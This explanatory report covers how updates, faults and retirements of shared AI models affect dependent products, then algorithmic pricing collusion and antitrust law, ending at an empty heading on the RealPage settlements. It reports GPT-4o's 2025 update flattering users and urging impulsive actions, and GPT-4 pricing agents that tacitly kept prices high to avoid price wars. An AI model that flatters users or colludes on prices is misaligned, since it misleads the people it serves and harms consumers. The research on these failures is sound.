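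The most obvious kind of update changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but keeps its name. Customers request a model by name and don't see its weights. Some names are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company moved one alias, "chat-latest", to a new version five times between late May and late November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for commercial products, but any product built on this alias switched models each time.

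A provider can also keep the same weights and change other parts of the system, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request), safety filters, and default settings like how long the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, for example, can stop an agent's conversation for review. Customers who write their own system prompts avoid some of these changes, but those who buy a finished assistant get all of them.

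A model can also get worse through a serving fault, in which its weights and instructions are correct but the system running them has an error. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their tests.

Finally, a provider can retire a model, which forces everyone who still uses it to move.

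### What pinning a snapshot protects against

Customers can avoid unannounced changes to a model's weights by requesting a snapshot, a fixed version that usually has a date in its name. When OpenAI made the names of several audio and video models refer to newer versions in January 2026, customers could keep the old behaviour by requesting the earlier snapshot. But requesting a snapshot does not freeze the servers that run it, so it gives no protection from serving faults and little from new filters.

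A developer can keep a product on one model version only until the provider retires that version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires, and the earliest retirement dates for the company's newest models are about a year after release. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced the retirement of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot dated 29 September 2025, and requests for it have failed since 30 November 2026. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In October 2026, it gave three months' notice for the last GPT-4o snapshots, which had been in service for about two years.

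Companies that resell access can shorten these periods. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May for dropping Claude Opus 4, six weeks before Anthropic retired the model. DigitalOcean, a hosting company, gives 14 days' notice by default, although it may adjust this to the provider's schedule. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the result depends on a setting the customer chose when deploying the model. Microsoft explains that some deployments switch to a newer version automatically, while those that have opted out of upgrades stop working on the retirement date. Automatic upgrades can therefore give a firm a model it may never have tested, and a firm that pinned its model out of caution and then forgot about it will have an outage.

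Retiring old models can also lead more customers to rely on the same one. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano, which have shutdown dates between December 2026 and April 2027. Firms that were spread across these six models, which make somewhat different errors, may all end up on one. New customers also have fewer old versions to choose from, because Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users since September 2026. These changes are less abrupt than an alias that switches overnight, because notice periods spread the moves over weeks or months and customers don't have to follow the recommendation.

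### Negative flips

An update can raise a model's accuracy and still make it fail on cases the old version got right. Researchers call these failures negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) used the term for image classifiers and argued that consistency between versions can matter as much in practice as a lower error rate.

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, as follows:

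| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 87% | 3% |
| Old version wrong | 5% | 5% |

The gain of two percentage points is the 5% of cases that are newly right minus the 3% that are newly wrong. If 200 deployers each use the model for 10,000 decisions a day, errors across those 2 million decisions fall from 200,000 a day to 160,000. But 60,000 of the remaining errors are decisions that the old version would have got right, and these new errors begin at the same time for all the deployers.

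The two accuracy figures alone give little information about how many cases flip from right to wrong. An update that raises accuracy from 90% to 92% could cause no negative flips, or it could cause them in as many as 8% of cases if the old version got right every case the new one gets wrong. If the two versions' errors were independent, the rate would be 7.2%. To find the actual number, somebody has to run both versions on the same cases and compare the results one by one.

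The flips may also be spread unevenly. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, an update could take the model from judging all of them correctly to judging all of them wrongly, and those flips would account for only a third of the 3%. Each deployer would still see its average accuracy rise. Comparing results with competitors on the same model wouldn't reveal the problem, because their results would have shifted in the same way.

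People who work with a system learn where it tends to go wrong and check those cases more carefully. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate version can make the person and the system perform worse together, because it makes new errors in cases where the person has learned to trust the system. An update to a shared model makes this experience out of date in every office that uses the model.

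### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known bad update was OpenAI's change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

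The update combined several changes, including a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. Separate assessments can miss combined effects even when one developer makes all the changes.

OpenAI's usual pre-release tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company relied on the test and trial results. None of its release tests measured flattery. A business that judged its own chatbot by customer satisfaction might well have approved the same update. OpenAI had also expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, so users had little reason to look for it.

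### Faults at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Three bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 took longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the first to 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers meant for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made this much worse, and the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The other two bugs disrupted how the model picks each next word, so some people who wrote in English got stray Thai or Chinese characters.

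Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. Its standard tests had missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause.

These faults didn't affect every dependent product equally. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two bugs did not affect outside platforms. Misrouting was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Two firms using the same snapshot could therefore have seen very different error rates in the same month, so for this type of fault, how a firm accesses a model can matter as much as which model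 it uses.

In spring 2026 it was Claude Code's own settings and software that caused trouble. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every turn instead, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. The fix came on 10 April.
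- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it.

The second change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API had no problems, which fits the point that a finished product exposes its users to more kinds of change than the model alone does.

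### Measuring drift from outside

All these accounts come from the companies responsible. The first widely read outside measurement was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code.

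The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. They were right, and the code inside the formatting marks may have been as good as before. But software that fed the model's answers straight into another program would still have stopped working, so a change in behaviour can harm a dependent product as much as a loss of ability can.

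Later measurements are scattered. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) showed in *MUSCLE* that an additional training step can cut negative flips by up to 40% when a developer moves from one generation of Meta's Llama models to the next. This suggests that the number of flips depends partly on how much effort developers put into avoiding them. During the Claude Code problems of 2026, the engineer Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions and, according to InfoQ (2026), found a shift from studying code first to editing it first, along with shallower reasoning. Anthropic's explanation closely matches the symptoms she described, though it doesn't confirm all her claims. Such logs record different tasks in different weeks, so they can be used to detect a change but are a poor way to count flips.

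### Outages and withdrawn access

When a model provider has an outage, every decision that depends on its models fails at once. In December 2024, OpenAI deployed a new monitoring tool that overloaded the systems controlling its server clusters, and its services were down or degraded for more than four hours. A provider that is available 99.5% of the time is unavailable for about 44 hours a year, and all its customers lose service during the same hours.

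The July 2024 failure at the security company CrowdStrike shows how widely one faulty update to ordinary software can cause damage. The company sent a defective configuration file to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million machines had crashed, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind on CrowdStrike's main program, a precaution much like pinning a snapshot, but this type of file went to everyone regardless of that setting.

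Hosted AI models should be easier to repair, because a fix on the provider's servers takes effect from the next request. Many of the crashed computers could not start up to receive the corrected file, so staff had to fix them by hand, one at a time. An outage is also easy to notice, and a firm can respond by sending its cases to human staff, if it still has some. When a tool becomes slightly worse at certain cases, the change is harder to notice, so the firm keeps using it.

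A second provider is the usual safeguard, but firms need to test the switch. OpenAI's interface returns a "slow down" error when a customer's traffic rises too quickly, which happens when a firm using OpenAI as its backup suddenly sends all its traffic there. If many firms choose the same backup, they may overload it together.

Access can also end for commercial reasons. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to several Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf at the time. Published notice periods protect customers when models are routinely retired, but may not protect them in a dispute with the supplier.

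### Who has to check the product again

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it complies with the law before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A deployer or other third party that makes such a change becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

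It is unclear whether a new foundation model inside an old product counts. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) considers a CV-screening vendor that switches to a newer model, which significantly changes its tool's accuracy. CERRE is a think tank that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft for this series. The answer depends on whether the vendor's original assessment anticipated such switches, so vendors have a reason to describe future changes broadly from the start. In the worked example above, average accuracy rises and the purpose stays the same, so each vendor might reasonably conclude that it has nothing to reassess, despite the 60,000 newly wrong decisions a day.

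CERRE also describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and two others use its score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Its declared plan covers the update, so the update probably doesn't count as substantial. But a given score now means something different, and the alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The combination has changed in a way that matters to patients without any single product changing enough to require a new assessment.

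Small updates raise the same difficulty as they accumulate. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider checking periodically whether minor updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns that these checks would add to the compliance burden.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on when a modified foundation model counts as a new one mainly cover modifications by firms other than the original provider. As a rough test, such a firm becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The original provider's later work on a model is part of that model's life cycle, so the provider's updates generally do not create a new model in law, however much they change the model's behaviour.

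Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, looked for a test based on behaviour instead. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and compared two measures. One scores both versions on a few broad abilities and adds up the differences. The other, called CAPA, compares their answers question by question:

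κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. A κ of 1 means the versions always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than unrelated models would.

In the worked example, if each decision is yes or no, the versions agree on 92% of cases (both right on 87% and both wrong on 5%). Unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree on 83.6%, so κ is about 0.51. An update with the same accuracies but no negative flips would have a κ of about 0.88. The first measure could easily miss this difference because overall ability is the same in both cases.

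Pacchiardi and colleagues nevertheless prefer the first measure, because general-purpose models do so many things that no manageable set of questions would represent them. That makes sense for deciding whether a model as a whole is new. The second measure is more useful to a lender that wants to know which applicants an update affects, and the lender can calculate it on its own cases. The study leaves the threshold to policymakers. It also excludes changes to prompts and to the tools around a model, so it would not have covered the 2026 changes to Claude Code's settings.

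In the United States, makers of medical devices can agree on a plan for future changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a company that trains its own model and decides when to update it. A company that rents a foundation model can commit to running certain tests, but it can hardly describe what its supplier's next model will do. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that even developers will soon be able to set reliable limits on how much a model's behaviour will change with further training.

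### Repairs also arrive everywhere at once

An update to a shared model can also fix every dependent product at once. When OpenAI fixed a small image bug in GPT-5.4 in March 2026, customers had to do nothing. If 200 firms each ran their own copy, some would install a fix late or never. In the worked example, the update corrects 100,000 decisions a day and spoils 60,000, so a firm that stays on the old version avoids the new errors but keeps a larger number of old ones.

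On those numbers, everyone should update. The argument for a slower release is that nobody knows beforehand which updates are good. Suppose a provider gives an update to only 20 of the 200 deployers for the first week. If it is the good update, the other 180 make 36,000 avoidable errors a day, or about 250,000 over the week. If it is a bad one that cuts accuracy from 90% to 80%, the delay spares them 180,000 errors a day, or about 1.26 million over the week. Assuming that all errors do equal harm and that a week is enough to spot a bad update, waiting does less harm than immediate release if more than one update in six is that bad. Few updates to major models have been that bad, so quick release often looks better on error counts alone.

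But errors don't all do equal harm. A wrongly refused loan can do more harm than a correctly approved one does good, and damage can grow faster than the number of simultaneous errors, as with the hundred lenders, which would lower the one-in-six figure. Developers also have to measure the right thing in the trial group. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but those users liked its flattering responses.

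## How shared pricing software can raise prices without an agreement

Shared software can also do harm when it works as intended. If competitors let software set their prices, customers may pay more even though the competitors never speak to each other and each firm only wants the best price for itself.

Pricing software can raise prices without an agreement in three ways. First, a common vendor (one supplier whose software makes or recommends decisions for several competing firms) may pool the firms' private data and use it to price for each of them. Second, a common vendor may keep each firm's data separate but give them all similar pricing rules, which then react to each other in a way that keeps prices up. Third, firms with no common vendor may each use a program that learns not to undercut competitors because undercutting leads to a price war.

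### Two firms and one vendor

Take two firms that sell similar products. Each firm's sales are:

q = 100 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price

Neither firm has any costs, so profit is price times sales. If a firm raises its price by 1, it loses one sale and its rival gains half a sale. A firm that takes its rival's price as given earns most by charging 50 plus a quarter of that price. When both do this, they each charge 66.7. Somebody choosing both prices to maximise total profit would set each at 100, because sales that move from one firm to the other still count towards the total.

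| | Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pricing | 66.7 | 66.7 | 4,444 | 4,444 |
| Joint pricing | 100 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| A raises its price alone | 100 | 66.7 | 3,333 | 5,556 |
| B undercuts the joint price | 100 | 75 | 3,750 | 5,625 |

A firm that raises its price to 100 first loses a quarter of its profit, and if both firms were at 100, either would earn more by dropping to 75. A vendor that serves both firms can recommend the two prices at the same time, so neither has to go first.

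The vendor also has both firms' sales records, so it can distinguish customers who switch to the rival from customers who stop buying. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA, 2024) used two median estimates from research on US flats. If one building raises its rent by 1%, demand for its flats falls by 4.79%, but if all buildings raise rents by 1% together, demand falls by only 1.93%. Software that prices a building using the second figure will recommend a much higher rent than software using the first.

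A vendor can reach the joint price without pooling any data. Suppose its program always moves the two firms' prices together and learns about each firm's demand only from that firm's own sales. Each firm's records will show sales falling by only half a unit for every 1 added to its price, because the rival's price rose too. If the program attributes this drop to the firm's own price alone, it will recommend a price of 100 to both firms. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, mention earlier research that found such "collusion by mistake" in revenue software that ignored competitors when it estimated demand.

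Price-matching rules have the same effect. If a rival's software copies every price change within seconds, a firm's sales are 100 − 0.5 × price, and the most profitable price is again 100. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains that a difference in speed alone can also raise prices. A firm that reprices once a week knows that a faster rival will undercut it whatever it does, so it has less reason to price low. In the two-firm example, the slow firm charges 71.4 and the fast one 67.9. Both earn more than they would if they set prices at the same time, without having to punish each other or share a vendor.

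### What a vendor has to gain

A vendor earns fees from its software, so its customers' prices matter to it only insofar as they affect what customers will pay for the software. In a series of papers, Joseph Harrington, an economist at the Wharton School, has examined what prices such a vendor would recommend. Software that sets a high markup is hard to sell. If firm A uses software that charges 100, firm B can earn 5,625 by refusing the software and charging 75. As a customer, it would earn 5,000 minus the fee.

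Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, found that the vendor therefore leaves the average price alone but makes prices rise and fall more with demand. For example, the 100 in the demand formula might be 80 in slow months and 120 in busy ones, with only the software able to tell which is coming. Two firms that each had their own such software would charge 53.3 in slow months and 80 in busy ones. A vendor that wants the highest fee both firms will pay would set prices of 46.7 and 86.7. The wider swings make the software more valuable to two firms that both use it, but they don't help a firm that refuses it, because that firm has to set one price for all months and only its rival's average price affects its profit.

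The average price is 66.7 both before and after adoption, but customers now pay more in busy months, when they buy more. With these numbers, customers lose three and a half times what the firms gain. Comparing average prices would not reveal this harm.

In practice, firms can often ignore a recommendation. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) allows for this in a model of a market with many firms. The vendor in the model could get customers to accept a markup by threatening to cut off any that disobeyed, but it earned more without the markup. It used the threat instead to make customers follow the wider price swings. The paper discloses that Harrington had worked for a defendant in a lawsuit over this kind of software. Another of his papers, *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (Harrington, 2025), is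 less favourable to vendors and accepts that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend high prices without its customers' knowledge. How the vendor is paid also matters. Harrington's 2022 model assumes a fixed fee, because a vendor paid out of competing firms' profits could act as the manager of a cartel.

A vendor and its customers are well placed to coordinate if they want to. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, points out that the vendor regularly receives its customers' actual prices, so it can see at once who has departed from the recommendation and can punish them by withdrawing the service. He adds that useful software makes coordination easier. In the two-firm example, B gains 625 by leaving and undercutting, but if the software's forecasts are worth more than that to B after the fee, B will stay even at a price of 100. Evidence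 that a product helps its users therefore doesn't show that it leaves competition unharmed.

Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, compared a vendor that may use one client's private demand data to set another's price with a vendor that may not. Pooling this data made each firm's price more sensitive to changes in either firm's demand, and the firms' prices moved together more closely. This effect is different from a markup, and a ban on pooling would not stop the mistaken estimates or matching rules described above.

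### Programs that learn not to undercut

Two firms with separate software can also keep prices high if each expects the other to punish a price cut. A firm that cuts its price from 100 to 75 gains 625 in the first period. If its rival then goes back to 66.7 permanently, the firm earns 4,444 instead of 5,000 in every later period, and by the third period it has lost more than it gained. Software that responds within an hour makes the profitable first period very short.

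Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs would discover this by themselves. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation. It sometimes tries a price at random, observes the profit and updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much it values future profit. In the main experiments, two programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, which gives each program 3,375 scores to learn. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the outcome as:

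Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across the settings, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%. In the two-firm example above, each firm's profit would then be between 4,833 and 4,944. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so Calvano and colleagues also tested programs that gave less weight to future profits. With δ at 0.35, Δ fell from over 80% to 16%, and rounding in the list of prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. With three or four programs, prices also stayed well above the competitive level, though not as far above it as with two.

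The experiment shows that such behaviour can emerge without instructions, but at typical settings the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down. That is 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Language models remove this obstacle because their developers have already trained them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The agents could not communicate and did not know that their competitor was a machine. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no hint that they should cooperate. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, running 21 sessions of 300 periods with each. One set repeated that profit came first, while the other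 mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

A reader would probably not object to the first set of instructions. The missing hint about lower prices did not cause the difference, since agents with those instructions answered correctly when asked whether undercutting sells more.

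The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. In their notes, 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices or merely accompanied them, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in all 42 sessions and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Human managers can behave similarly. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimated the profit from undercutting. The experiments compare the agents' prices with the competitive price, which good human managers might also exceed, so the results do not show how much more the agents would charge than those managers.

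The results also hold with GPT-5.2, a newer and much more capable model than GPT-4, according to the August 2026 version of Fish and colleagues' paper.

The similarity of the agents also matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents of the same kind kept prices high, and pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one weakened the effect. A difference in model size did not weaken it much, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. Competitors that build separate pricing agents on the same foundation model may therefore get some of the effects of a common vendor without choosing one. In the same study, instructing agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the normal competitive level. A one-sentence instruction can apparently undo the effect in a laboratory,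 but firms have little reason to add it because it would lower their profit.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The first large field study covers German petrol stations, which have to report their prices publicly. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, and how quickly it reacted to rivals, to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures jumped within four weeks of each other. Two of the researchers describe this method in a separate article (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). About 20% of stations qualified as adopters, and most of the jumps came in mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

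Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so Assad and colleagues used each brand's overall rate of adoption to predict whether a station would adopt. Adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. Pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage, because the margin is only part of the price.

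Better forecasting alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because it should also benefit stations with no local competitor. In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow an increase. This response resembles punishment for undercutting. The study does not show whether competing stations used the same vendor, so it cannot separate the effect of a common vendor from that of independent programs.

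### Rents in the United States

Research on American flats fills that gap because it identifies the software. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) uses archived surveys, press releases and social media profiles to find out when property managers adopted one of two programs. These were RealPage's YieldStar and LRO, which RealPage bought from another company in December 2017. The paper combines the adoption dates with yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million flats.

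Some of the findings support the software's defenders. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it charged lower rents than similar buildings nearby and had fewer empty flats. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty flats. Both results are consistent with software that simply responds to demand faster than human managers do.

But where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Nearby use of the other program made no significant difference. Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated renters' demand in ten cities and worked out the costs that would explain each building's rent, assuming first that landlords priced separately and then that users of the same program priced jointly. Under the correct assumption, unexplained changes in cost should be unrelated to outside factors that affect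 only the markup. For both programs before the purchase, joint pricing among users of the same program fitted the data better than separate pricing. They found no significant sign of joint pricing between users of different programs.

According to the US government's complaint against RealPage, LRO relied less on rivals' private data than YieldStar did. If users of both programs set prices as if jointly, they may not have needed pooled data to do so. However, Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to either algorithm, so they cannot say how joint pricing would have come about.

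The study estimates that rents were on average $25 a month per flat higher under joint pricing than under separate pricing, across about 4.2 million flats. It puts the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying those two figures gives closer to $1.3 billion. The overcharge is small for any one tenant, and a single landlord's accounts would not show how much of the rent came from joint pricing.

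### Telling better forecasts from coordination

In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues put the rent increase in that research at about 1.5%, far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. They argue that the increase is small because landlords gain little from coordinating when neighbouring buildings are full, since a tenant put off by a high rent has nowhere else to go. American flats were 94.3% occupied on average in February 2026.

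They also argue that shared occupancy data can lower rents, because a landlord who sees that a neighbour has empty flats has a reason to cut its own rent, and the neighbour then has to respond. They say better forecasts help tenants too, since a landlord who is unsure about future demand may hold a flat empty in the hope of a better offer. The four researchers got these results from a model they solved by computer, and two of them have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. The argument about forecasts fits what happened in the recession, but it fits less well with the lower occupancy that Calder-Wang and Kim found where many neighbours used the same program.

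Rents alone cannot settle the matter, because both explanations predict higher rents in a boom. Rents and occupancy together are more informative:

| | Users compared with non-users in a recession | Users compared with non-users in a boom | As more neighbours use the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster response to demand | Lower rents, fewer empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats | Users' rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
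| Joint pricing | Higher rents, more empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats | Users' rents rise and occupancy falls |

The observed pattern matches faster response in the recession and joint pricing in the last column, so the software may well have enabled both. Calder-Wang and Kim warn that the last column isn't conclusive either, because a local rise in costs could also raise rents and lower occupancy. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), is developing a further test. It calculates which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords merely had better information, to identify rents that could last only if undercutting were punished.

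Harrington (2024) proposes a simpler comparison, between the average price charged by firms using a vendor's software and the number of firms using it. The paper shows that this price should rise with each new adopter if firms coordinate their decisions to adopt, but should not depend on the number of adopters if they decide separately. A public record of which firms use which software, and since when, would make this test possible in many more markets. It would be most useful alongside data on sales, costs and how often managers override the software's recommendations, since RealPage's customers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of them.

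The most direct evidence would come from the software itself. RealPage has said that it estimates how sensitive demand is to price, but Calder-Wang and Kim could not determine whether it estimates how demand responds to one landlord's rent or to the rents of all its customers together. An authority with access to the code could check this. It could also run the audit that Harrington suggests, getting prices from the software under the same demand conditions while changing only the share of competitors that use it.

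## Antitrust liability when competitors use the same pricing vendor

Proof that shared software raised prices is not enough to win an antitrust case. In the United States and the European Union, most firms may charge whatever customers will pay, and liability depends on how competitors arrived at their prices. In the two-firm example, customers pay 100 instead of 66.7 whether the owners agreed on the higher price or each reached it by watching the other. The agreement would be a crime in the US, but firms may legally set prices by watching each other. When a common vendor recommends a price of 100, a court has to decide whether the arrangement is closer to an agreement or to firms watching each other.

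### Why the law depends on agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Since every contract restrains somebody, the Supreme Court has long limited the prohibition to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement. When competitors make the same decision separately, lawyers call it parallel conduct, and it is lawful even if each firm knows what the others are doing and takes it into account. This is partly because managers could obey a court order to stop meeting but not one to ignore a rival's prices.

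Price-fixers seldom leave a written agreement, so plaintiffs usually rely on circumstantial evidence. They need to show parallel conduct and "plus factors," which are facts that make a secret agreement more likely. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), an appeal about hotel software, the Third Circuit listed three: a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, a motive and a reluctance to cut prices may show only that the firms watch each other closely, so courts tend to want more evidence.

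An agreement among competitors to fix prices is illegal "per se", or automatically, and the defendants cannot argue that it did no harm. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The classification matters a great deal to defendants in software cases because only the rule of reason allows them to argue that better forecasts help customers.

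A vendor with 50 competing customers has 50 contracts, none of them between competitors. Plaintiffs who want to show price-fixing therefore allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts between the vendor and each customer.

Competitors can form an illegal conspiracy without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor took part knowing that the others had received the same proposal. US antitrust agencies apply similar reasoning to pricing software. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing*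 (2025) describes their argument that a vendor's invitation to act together can create an agreement if competitors respond by signing up. The agencies also argue that using a common algorithm to set starting prices can be illegal even if the final prices differ.

### What RealPage's software did

The US government's main case of this kind concerned RealPage, the largest supplier of rent-setting software for American flats. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains its settlement with the company, two RealPage programs, YieldStar and AIRM, took in rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts. This data came from the software that landlords used for routine work such as collecting rent. Landlords who used a third program, LRO, entered their own information, which sometimes included sensitive private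 data.

AIRM estimated how likely people were to apply for a flat in a given building and how likely current tenants were to renew. It used these estimates and the building's target number of leases to recommend a price for each floor plan and flat. Competitors' private data also determined a price floor and a price ceiling. According to the complaint, recommendations could rise above the ceiling but never fell below the floor. A built-in rule also raised the recommended price of a floor plan once it reached its target occupancy.

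Landlords could refuse a recommendation, but accepting it took less effort. An auto-accept setting put recommended prices into effect without a separate decision. According to the complaint, managers who wanted a different price also had to justify it, and RealPage's pricing advisers could take a disagreement to the manager's superior.

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that RealPage had illegally monopolised the market for its type of pricing software, and that each landlord's contract with RealPage was an agreement to share sensitive data through the software and use it to align pricing. They argued that these contracts, taken together, harmed competition, and didn't base their case on a promise among landlords to charge particular rents.

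### The RealPage settlements

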